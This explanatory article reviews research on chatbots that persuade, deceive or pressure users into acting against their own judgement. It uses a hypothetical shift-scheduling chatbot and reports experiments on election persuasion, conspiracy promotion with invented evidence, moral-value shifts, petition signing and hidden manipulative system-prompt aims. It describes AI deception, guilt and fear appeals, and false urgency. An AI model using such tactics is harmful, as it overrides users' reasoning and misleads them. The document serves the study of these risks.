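# Persuasion and role-based pressure by conversational AI that moves users against their judgement

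## What does it mean to be moved against one's own judgement?

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are programs that converse with people in ordinary language. People consult them about work, health and money, and some keep one for company. A chatbot can argue a case, flatter, plead, mislead or give orders, and the person may end up doing something they had decided against, such as passing on a secret, spending past a limit, breaking a rule or staying in a conversation they meant to leave. Researchers in psychology, computer science and philosophy study how this happens, but they do not always mean the same thing by it. Someone who gives away a secret to a chatbot, for example, may have heard a good argument, been told a lie or grown tired of saying no.

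People have long influenced one another in this way, but El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that AI changes the risk. A chatbot can adjust its approach after every reply, and over a long exchange it can move someone in steps too small to notice. Humans also do not review the vast number of conversations that take place.

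A modern chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can plausibly continue almost any text, and then train further to give useful answers. The operator, who puts the chatbot into service, can place written instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the conversation. The user normally does not see them. An operator may use the system prompt to set a tone or a subject, but it can also contain an aim hidden from the user, such as steering them towards one product.

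### One disclosure, told three ways

Suppose Nadia works in a warehouse, and her colleague Owen has told her in confidence that he has epilepsy. She has thought about it and decided to tell no one. Her employer's chatbot, which arranges the shifts, asks her why Owen was away last week.

Perhaps the chatbot gives Nadia reasons: Owen is on tomorrow's list of forklift drivers, a seizure at the wheel could kill somebody, and the company nurse can move him to other work without telling his manager why. These are all true, and she can check them. After thinking them over, she changes her judgement, concludes that the nurse ought to know, and asks the chatbot to pass the message on.

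Now suppose the chatbot instead tells Nadia, falsely, that Owen has signed a consent form and that the record only needs her confirmation. Nadia, who would never have spoken without his consent, confirms the diagnosis and thinks no more about it. Her reasoning was sound, but the chatbot bypassed her judgement by giving her a false premise.

Or the chatbot keeps asking, without offering reasons or lies. It tells her that the rota is stuck, that eleven people are waiting, and that a good team member would help. Nadia thinks it is just as wrong to tell as she did at the start, but after the sixth request she types "epilepsy" to make it stop. Her judgement hasn't changed, but the chatbot's insistence has overridden it.

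In all three cases, the chat log ends with a refusal and then a disclosure, so a researcher who counts only disclosures will count all of them.

When Nadia gives in while still disapproving, she shows what philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes it as free, intentional action contrary to one's better judgement, meaning one's judgement, wise or not, about which option is better overall. The action must conflict with what the person thinks when she acts. If it conflicts only with what she thought an hour earlier, she has just changed her mind. By that standard, only the worn-down Nadia acts against her judgement. The deceived Nadia agrees, at the time, with what she is doing, but she would not if she knew the truth.

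It therefore helps to start from a person's *considered judgement*, meaning what they think they ought to do, on reflection and before the influence begins. A *boundary* is a limit that the person holds to, such as a moral rule, a secret, a spending cap or a decision to log off. Nadia crosses her boundary in every version of the story, and the remaining question is how she came to do so.

Some philosophers have denied that anyone ever does what the worn-down Nadia does. R. M. Hare held that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something will do it if they can. He thought that apparent exceptions either could not help themselves or were using "ought" in inverted commas, to report what others would say. The encyclopedia entry cites a counterexample from J. L. Austin, who imagines calmly taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner when there is one for each diner, perhaps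 against his principles. Austin seems to be right, but Hare's point about inverted commas matters for anyone who designs a questionnaire. A participant who ticks "it is wrong to share a colleague's medical details" may be reporting what others think rather than her own view. In that case, if she then shares them, nothing has overridden her judgement.

### Words for influence

*Persuasion*, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change someone's beliefs or actions through communication. If Nadia asks a chatbot about her bus and it tells her the bus is running late, she may change her plans, but this is not persuasion because the chatbot was not trying to change them. *Rational persuasion* relies on reasons that the person can inspect and reject. El-Sayed and colleagues sensibly add that arguments in a language or jargon the listener cannot follow do not qualify.

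*Manipulation* bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. Not every appeal to feeling is manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the examples of graphic warnings about texting while driving and dressing up for a job interview. Both influence people without argument, but it would be odd to call either manipulative. In practice, honest and dishonest influence occur together. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

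When manipulation causes a false belief, it is *deception*. The traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* requires that the deceiver cause the belief intentionally, knowing or believing it to be false. It does not require a false statement. For example, an academic can deceive hotel staff by truthfully booking a room as "Dr" in the hope that they will take him for a rich physician. But if Steffi tells Paul that there is no talk on Friday because she wrongly believes it, she misleads him but does not deceive him, since she made an honest mistake.

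That last distinction is hard to apply to chatbots, because they often produce false statements and whether they intend anything is disputed. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the dispute by defining manipulation by a model's output rather than its intent. They count an output as manipulative if it is likely to convince people by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making.

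*Pressure* gives refusal bad consequences or makes it uncomfortable, for example through guilt or insistence, but the person can still refuse. A chatbot that tells a user once, truthfully, that a late tax return brings a fine is not applying pressure, because the fine already existed. People often call guilt trips and nagging manipulation, and some philosophers do too. Robert Noggle's theory of manipulation helps show a reason to distinguish the two terms. Trickery gives a person a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure gets them to act against a judgement they still hold.

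*Coercion* is influence by threat or force that leaves no acceptable alternative. Kiener's *Coercion* starts from the robber's demand, "Your money or your life". An ordinary job offer is not coercion, because it proposes to make the other person better off. On the majority view, a robbery is not coercion either if the victim thinks the gun is a fake and hands over the money out of pity, because the threat did not move him. The boundary between coercion and offers is disputed. Joel Feinberg thought that a millionaire coerces a poor woman if he offers to pay for her child's life-saving treatment on condition that she sleep with him. In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues described coercion by AI as still largely hypothetical.

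*Social engineering* means getting information, money or access from a person by deceiving or pressing them. NIST, the US standards agency, collects several official definitions in its glossary entry for the term. All of them involve trickery, and one mentions associating with the victim to gain their confidence and trust. A thief who guesses a password is not using social engineering, because he never deals with a person.

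*Role-based pressure* appeals to what someone in the person's position is supposed to do, as an employee, a parent, a friend or a partner, as in "A good team member would help". It often relies on *altercasting*, which means treating someone as the holder of a role so that they feel bound to act as the role requires. Eugene Weinstein and Paul Deutschberger introduced the term in *Some Dimensions of Altercasting* (1963) for projecting onto another person an identity that suits one's own goals. AURA Lab gives the example of a fundraising letter that opens "As someone who clearly cares about your community", which makes keeping the money feel like a betrayal of that role. A chatbot that asks whether a user is a nurse so that it can pitch its explanation at the right level is not applying this pressure, because it attaches no duty to the role.

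### Harm in the process, harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two harms that influence can cause. *Outcome harm* occurs when influence leaves the person worse off or leads them to hurt somebody else. *Process harm* is disrespect for the person's reasoning, which manipulation involves whether or not anything bad follows.

Process harm and harmful outcomes can occur separately. Rational persuasion does no process harm, but it can still end badly, as when someone follows sound advice about diet and develops an eating disorder. Manipulation can leave people better off and still be a way of not taking them seriously. Acting against one's own judgement is also sometimes for the best. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery, but he fails to do it, and this is for the best because his judgement is wrong.

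In a later Google DeepMind paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) use a separate measure for each kind of harm. Their stand-in for process harm is *propensity*, how often a model uses manipulative tactics. They calculate it as the share of the model's replies that contain at least one of eight cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. Their stand-in for outcome harm is *efficacy*, how much people's beliefs or actions change. They believe an attempt to subvert someone's reasoning does process harm even if it fails, so it makes sense to count attempts.

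Efficacy is the looser of the two proxies because it shows only that people moved. They may not have been worse off, and an honest argument in the same conversation may have moved them instead of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this, so they call the measure "persuasive" efficacy. They could hardly have measured real harm, because research ethics forbids inflicting it on participants for that purpose.

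### How to read an experiment

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, investment and health. These were *randomised experiments*, meaning that chance decided who received which treatment, so apart from luck, the groups differed only in how the researchers treated them. About a third of the participants formed the *control group*, used for comparison, and read a set of cards arguing for one side instead of talking to the AI. The others talked to a language model whose system prompt gave it a hidden aim. For half of them, the prompt also instructed the model to use manipulative tactics; for the other half, it instructed the model not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The researchers needed the control group to separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of spending ten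 minutes on the subject.

Suppose 20 of every 100 people in a control group give away a secret, and 30 of every 100 do so in a group that talks to a chatbot. The difference is 10 *percentage points*. It is also a 50 per cent increase, which sounds larger. Akbulut and colleagues report *odds ratios*. In this example, the odds of disclosure are 30 to 70 with the chatbot and 20 to 80 without it, so the odds ratio is 30/70 divided by 20/80, or about 1.7. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

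For answers on a scale, researchers often report a *standardised effect size*, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 and the chatbot group averages 5 points higher than the control group, the effect size is 0.25. A common rule of thumb calls 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.25 means that about 60 per cent of the chatbot group score above the control group's average, compared with 50 per cent if the chatbot had no effect.

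These figures describe groups and don't show which individuals the chatbot influenced. In the example of the secret, 20 people in 100 reveal it without any chatbot, so most of the 30 in 100 who reveal it to a chatbot would probably have revealed it anyway.

### What would show action against judgement

To show that people acted against their own judgement, researchers need to record three things: what each person thought they ought to do before the chatbot began to influence them, an act that went against that view, and whether the person stands by the act after learning how the chatbot influenced them. Without a record of the earlier view, researchers cannot rule out that the person was already willing, or had no view and simply obliged. If they record no act, they can show only that the person now says something different.

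Asking Nadia afterwards whether she stands by her confirmation distinguishes the Nadia who heard about the forklift, who still thinks the nurse ought to know, from the other two. The deceived Nadia takes her confirmation back once she learns that Owen signed nothing, and the worn-down Nadia never endorsed hers. To tell those two apart, we also have to ask what she thought as she typed.

There is reason for some caution about what people say afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on weakness of will discusses Alison McIntyre's work on people who abandon a resolution and rationalise it by deciding that keeping it was not best after all. In a debriefing, they look just like people convinced by a good argument. This is one reason to record the earlier view in specific terms. A person who sets a spending limit because they expect temptation, and drops it when the temptation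 comes, has failed in some way even if they no longer disapprove of exceeding the limit.

Akbulut and colleagues' design meets only part of this test. Participants rated their opinion on a 100-point scale before the conversation, which gives a starting point, but they rated the merits of a policy, a fund or a food supplement, not what they ought to do. In the policy studies, the petition people could then sign always matched their final opinion, so signing could contradict their initial view but not the one they had just given. Participants also completed the last survey before the researchers told them the truth, so nobody knows how many would have stood by what they did.

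## How far can a conversation with an AI change what people believe and do?

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure beliefs. Researchers ask people what they think, have them talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and ask again. This shows how much each person's opinion changed, but not whether they acted on it. A few newer experiments count signatures and donations, and in these, the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to act.

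### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models, and rated the statements again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue on one of 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

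The average conversation moved opinion about 9 points towards the model's side on the agreement scale, which does not mean that 9 people in 100 changed sides. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, compares the effect to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, while still preferring white wine. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41 per cent further than reading a 200-word message that the same model had written.

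Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes one model more persuasive than another. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with ten times the computing power in training associated with a gain of 1.6 points. *Post-training*, the further training that developers give a model once it can continue text, can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were equal in size but released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points.

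The researchers also did their own post-training, using more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how far each possible reply would move the person. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the second model picked the most promising. This raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could do the same without being restricted by any developer's safeguards.

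*Personalisation*, which means fitting the argument to the individual, added very little. The researchers gave models each participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained some models on data that included age, gender and party. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

What the model talked about made more difference. Of the eight instructions the researchers tried, the most persuasive told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that campaigners regard highly did worse than the bare instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a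 conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The chatbots' claims were often wrong, which makes this look less like rational persuasion. Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of the claims accurate overall, and the share fell as the models became more persuasive. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with every setting at its most persuasive would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. With those settings, it made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30 per cent of them were inaccurate.

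The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. The errors would then be a by-product, but someone who hears 22 claims in a few minutes, though free to reject them, still has almost no chance to check them.

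### Voters with a candidate in mind

People may have had less firm views on many of the 707 issues than on who should be president. In an experiment that *Nature* published in the same week, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates before elections in three countries. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that, among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, voters who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate.

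David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect", though it was larger than campaign advertisements usually achieve. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the shift remained a month later.

Facts mattered here too, as the model became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using them. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told both to stick to the facts.

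Participants in this experiment knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and some of them changed their views anyway. A Trump voter who ends up 4 points warmer towards Harris has revised an opinion slightly and would probably still vote for Trump. If the claims that persuaded him were true, he is like Nadia in the case where she heard about the forklift; if they were false, he is closer to Nadia in the case where she believed in the consent form, except that the chatbot may not have intended to deceive him.

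### Arguing for what is false

If people respond to facts, true conclusions might have an advantage because more good facts support them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue against the theory or for it, and in most of the experiments they allowed it to lie.

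The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Participants' belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 12.1 points out of 100 when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 when the model argued for it. The ordinary GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and almost as effectively. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the ordinary GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

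Participants also preferred the model that misled them. They rated its arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and found it less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest this may be because people had picked theories they found half-credible, so a model arguing for the theory was agreeing with them. However, large changes of mind were more common towards the truth. Sixteen per cent of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

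In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It was still about as good at arguing against conspiracy theories, but its success in promoting them fell by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points. This was partly because, in 15 per cent of conversations, the model did not make the case for the conspiracy theory and often ended up arguing against it. When it did make the case, it still had 64 per cent of the ordinary model's effect, though only 6 per cent of its claims were rated false. It could mislead people by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out the context, so a listener who checked every claim would have found little to object to.

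Models differ in whether they follow instructions to argue for conspiracy theories. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues tested four newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

After the model had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them and gave them a second conversation, in which an AI rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. This is close to asking Nadia whether she stands by her confirmation now that she knows Owen signed nothing. Most participants, it seems, did not stand by their new belief. The comparison is imperfect because the correction was itself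 a persuasive conversation, so part of the drop may show only that people had now heard a good case from the other side. Participants had also been unsure to begin with, so the model had no settled judgement to overcome.

Changes in what people believed also did not closely match changes in what they were willing to say in public. Participants in the last experiment wrote a mock social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against the theory cut the share of people ready to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 9 points, a rise that could have been due to chance. People seem to be more careful about endorsing a theory publicly than about privately suspecting it is true.

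### Changing people's sense of right and wrong

In the studies described so far, chatbots changed people's opinions about policies, candidates and facts. Two studies from 2026 tested whether a chatbot can also change what people think is morally wrong, which is closer to their considered judgement.

In the smaller study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated on a nine-point scale the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each person then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided the topic of morality. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above the midpoint, and for strictness if it was below. The average rating in the leniency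 cases fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8 among the 47 people who came back. In the strictness cases, which involved only 26 people, it rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

Apart from the small numbers, the study is limited because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, so its influence would look the same as regression to the mean. This is the tendency of people who give an extreme rating one day to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has tried to influence them. The average of the comparison cases can't separate the two explanations, because it was already close to the middle. Teng and colleagues write that further analyses ruled out regression, but it would have been better to choose the direction of the push at random.

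They also conclude that participants did not notice the attempt, because the participants rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is rather indirect, since a person can notice that someone is arguing with them and like that person no less.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 124 people to one of two chatbots. One reasoned from moral rules, such as a ban on killing, and the other reasoned from consequences. Participants answered 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with their chatbot a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. Each chatbot drew people towards its own way of reasoning. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much they relied on rules and by 0.98 in how much they relied on consequences. Two weeks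 later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

In a second experiment with 274 Americans, Lyu and colleagues found signs that the effect extends to issues the chatbot never mentioned. People who had discussed dilemmas with the rule-based chatbot relied more on rules, and this was associated with less support for nearly all of eleven new policies, from compulsory organ donation to legal prostitution. The consequence-based chatbot had no such effect. The link between moral reasoning and policy support is less certain than the first result because it is a statistical estimate and people were not randomly assigned a way of reasoning.

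If these findings hold up, it is harder to detect when people act against their judgement. Suppose a chatbot persuades someone over several weeks that confidentiality matters less than they thought, and they then pass on a secret without feeling any conflict. A researcher who asked about their principles only at that moment would conclude that they had acted on them. To detect the change, the researcher would need a record of the person's views from before the first conversation.

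### From opinions to signatures

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether a conversation with an AI could get people to sign a petition. Their two experiments involved 14,779 people in the United Kingdom and used real petitions from real organisations, on subjects including nuclear weapons, the voting system, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants first said how far they supported the petition and the organisation. Most then talked for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that this was its purpose. The control group talked to a model about something neutral, such as recycling.

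Afterwards, every participant had the chance to sign. They counted as signatories only if they went to a separate web page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and pressed the button. They could give up at any point.

In the first experiment, in September 2025, the persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. People also gave the organisation more of the bonus they had earned for taking part, but only 8 pence more on average. They were 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with the organisation when the researchers offered to switch it to another charity. They put slightly more effort into a dull clicking task that raised money for the organisation, but this result depended on a single petition about child poverty. In the second experiment, in March 2026, signing rose by 19.7 points, and the share of people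 who directed a small donation to the organisation rose by 6.1 points.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports larger effects on giving. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a conversation with an AI raised donations by about 21 pence. That was nearly 15 pence more than the increase achieved by 18 professional fundraisers, who also typed to participants. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot that talked up sponsored products got shoppers to choose them about twice as often as one that only listed them first.

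The second petition experiment compared eight ways of getting people to act:

- *Information about the issue* gave facts and evidence, as in the earlier work on opinions.
- *Information about impact* explained what a single signature can achieve.
- *Emotional activation* tried to arouse empathy and outrage.
- *Anticipated regret* asked people to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing.
- *Implementation intentions* had people plan when, where and how they would sign.
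- *Commitment escalation* led people from agreeing with a value, to stating an intention, to making a pledge, so that signing was the consistent thing to do.
- *Identity labelling* described the participant as someone who puts their values into practice, so that signing was what a person like that would do.
- The last approach let the model use any or all of these.

All eight techniques increased signing, by fairly similar amounts. The combined approach raised it the most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning at 21.2 and commitment escalation at 20.6. Information about the issue raised it the least, by 16.2. Identity labelling, a mild form of altercasting, fell between information and commitment escalation. Commitment escalation is related to altercasting, because people who have just made a pledge may not want to look inconsistent. Neither technique did dramatically better than information.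 Hackenburg and colleagues think that the choice of technique matters less for action than getting people to talk to the chatbot at all.

The choice of technique mattered a good deal for opinions. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for the petition but the worst way to get signatures, and some other approaches had no clear effect on support. The researchers found no link across conditions between how much the conversations changed opinions and how many signatures they produced. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight approaches of the second, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Opinions also shifted more in conditions where people said they had learned more, but people in those conditions were no more likely to sign.

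The correlation is based on only eight approaches, and all of them raised signing by similar amounts, so there was little variation to explain. It also compares conditions, not people, so it can't show whether the particular people who signed had changed their minds. It does show that researchers can't assume that the approach that changes opinions most will also be best at producing action. Nearly everything known about what makes an AI persuasive, including the persuasive effect of dense facts, comes from studies of opinion.

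### Who signed?

In the second experiment, signing rose by nearly 20 points while support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, less than what is usually called a small effect. This could mean that the chatbot got people to sign petitions they didn't agree with, which would be acting against their judgement or close to it.

However, in their own data, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the rise in signing was concentrated among people who had supported the petition from the start, while the change in opinion was concentrated among everyone else. Political scientists distinguish persuasion, in the narrow sense of changing someone's mind, from mobilisation, which gets people to act on a view they already hold. The petition chatbot seems mainly to have mobilised people. The researchers had not planned this analysis for either experiment, so the result needs to be replicated,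 but they did check that supporters' opinions had not stayed the same merely because they were already at the top of the scale.

A supporter who signs has done what she already thought was a good idea. If anything, the chatbot may have helped her overcome a small weakness of will, since many people think they should do more for causes they care about but never get round to it.

Some people in these experiments may have crossed a boundary of their own without the data showing it. For example, a man might want more trees protected but never give his email address to campaigning organisations, because he knows that appeals for money will follow. If he signed the Woodland Trust's petition after seven friendly minutes with a chatbot, the data would show only a supporter who signed, even though he had broken his own rule. To detect cases like his, the researchers would have had to ask beforehand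 whether he was willing to sign petitions and hand over his address, as well as whether he wanted more trees protected. They would also have had to ask again after explaining what the chatbot had been doing, but they took their measurements before the debriefing.

The donation experiments leave a similar gap. Few people have a considered judgement against giving 21 pence to Save the Children. The participants probably had no plan for the money, and they donated it when a chatbot made a good case.

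### Would anyone listen outside a paid study?

Participants in nearly all of these experiments were paid to talk to a chatbot. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. A campaign using a language model would still have to find people willing to talk to it.

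In their study of opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues write that it is unclear whether people would keep up demanding political conversations outside a survey, and they call this perhaps the most important limit on their results. Their partial answer is that participants could have stopped after two turns for the same fee, but on average carried on for seven. But these participants had signed up to do surveys and set the time aside.

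Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

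This is the best evidence the sceptics have, and it partly supports both sides. The open conversation worked about as well as the survey experiments suggested it would, so their results are not a fluke. But most people don't often ask a chatbot about economic policy, and a chatbot that waits for them to do so will have few chances to argue. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument.

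Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that out-argue experts, so we should be able to see the results, but we can't. The argument has some merit, but successful covert persuasion would be hard for outsiders to detect, and a shift of a point or two in an election has many possible causes.

Sceptics can also point out that people had to do little in the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that the acts they measured in the petition study were relatively undemanding, and they don't know whether the effects would carry over to decisions such as vaccination or diet. Signing a petition takes a minute and is easily forgotten, whereas Nadia risked a colleague's job and his trust. We can't tell from these results how many people would do the same after a seven-minute chat.

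The last complaint is about how researchers measure persuasion. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object that most studies reduce it to the difference between two survey answers given shortly before and after a conversation. Their main target is research that uses chatbots to correct false beliefs, especially an earlier experiment on conspiracy beliefs by Costello's group. In the transcripts of that experiment, they found people pushing back because they thought the chatbot was naive. One person told the chatbot that it would believe anything written down. Wardle and colleagues argue that how people picture the chatbot affects whether they listen to it, but the surveys included no questions about this.

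The experimenters can reasonably reply that if participants had raised their ratings only to be agreeable, the change would probably have vanished once the conversation ended. In the study of opinions, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Some people had therefore really changed their minds, although more than half of the effect had faded.

The complaint about transcripts is harder to answer, and it matters more here. Researchers can tell from two ratings that a person moved from 40 to 55, but not whether she found the argument convincing, believed something false or got tired of disagreeing. The three Nadias differ in this way. Researchers have the conversations on file and could read them with that question in mind.

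The problem of attention also depends on who brings up the subject. Kalla's chatbot had to wait for users to bring up economic policy, which most people can go for weeks without mentioning. But Nadia has to talk to the chatbot that arranges her shifts, and it can ask about Owen whenever she logs in.

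## Do hidden aims and manipulative tactics work better than open argument?

When Nadia's chatbot brings up Owen, it may be pursuing an aim her employer gave it that she can't see. It may also flatter or frighten her. Hidden aims and manipulative tactics are separate, since a chatbot can pursue a secret aim with good arguments or use guilt to achieve an aim it has announced. In the experiments so far, chatbots with hidden aims moved many people, but instructing them to manipulate usually added little.

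To show that manipulation made the difference, researchers need to compare a manipulative conversation with a similar one without manipulation. Comparing a manipulative chatbot with a leaflet is not enough, because people may be responding to the conversation rather than the manipulation. None of the studies below includes every desirable comparison.

### Telling a model to manipulate

The Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, which the company released in late 2025. Two groups chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. In one group the model was told to manipulate, and in the other it was given only the covert goal. The control group read the one-sided information cards.

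The public policy task used three policies from each country. After giving their final opinion, participants could sign an anonymous petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a campaigning organisation, which the researchers had invented.

In the finance task, participants believed they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a riskier one with higher possible returns, then divided it again after the conversation or the cards. They could then ask to discuss the plan with a professional adviser. They could also stake a seemingly real $1 bonus on the plan, and the bonus might double, keep its value or halve.

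In the health task, participants chose between two fictitious food supplements, one stronger and one with milder side effects. One sleep supplement, for example, worked quickly but could leave a person groggy the next morning. Participants could ask to see a health adviser and could give up part of their bonus for a three-to-seven-day trial.

Each task tested a commitment in principle and a commitment of money. The researchers also counted how many people became surer of a view they already leaned towards, and how many crossed the midpoint of the scale to the side the model or the cards supported.

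On public policy, both chatbots beat the cards at strengthening opinions, reversing them and getting people to sign, but not at raising donations. The manipulative instructions made no detectable difference. In finance, both chatbots beat the cards at changing opinions and at getting people to stake their bonus. Here the manipulative instructions helped only in making people surer of a view they already leaned towards.

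The results for health differed from the rest. The chatbot with manipulative instructions reversed more opinions than the cards or the other chatbot, but neither chatbot led to more commitments than the cards. The chatbot without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions.

The researchers tested twelve outcomes, four in each domain. Manipulative instructions clearly worked better than a covert goal alone on two of them, both changes of opinion. The instructions had no detectable advantage on the six outcomes that measured commitments. Each condition had roughly 1,100 people in each domain, so the researchers would probably have detected a large advantage.

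Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. They suggest that conversation helped people with the technical detail of investing, whereas safety training may have made the model stiff on medical subjects. Participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. But the health cards it was compared with were unusually persuasive, which could also make the model look weak. The cards may have been persuasive because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups.

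Results also differed by country. Participants in India were more likely than those in the United Kingdom and the United States to make both kinds of commitment in the policy and health tasks, though they were less likely to become surer of their opinions. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views on policy and to donate. The researchers pooled the conditions for these comparisons, so the gaps may partly reflect how readily people in each country agree to such requests, whoever makes them.

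This design makes two comparisons, but only the one between the chatbots separates the effect of manipulative instructions from the effect of conversation itself. Neither compares a hidden aim with a declared one, because every chatbot had an aim and none told participants what it was. The study recorded participants' opinions beforehand, but not what they thought they ought to do.

### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

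For the policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check every chatbot reply for the eight manipulative cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the covert goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, attacks on other groups and appeals to guilt. Although the instructions more than tripled the share of replies containing a cue, the chatbot's efficacy on policy stayed about the same.

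This is less surprising given that even the chatbot with manipulative instructions used none of the eight cues in about 70 per cent of its replies. Both chatbots presumably spent most of their time arguing, and dense factual argument moved opinion most in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

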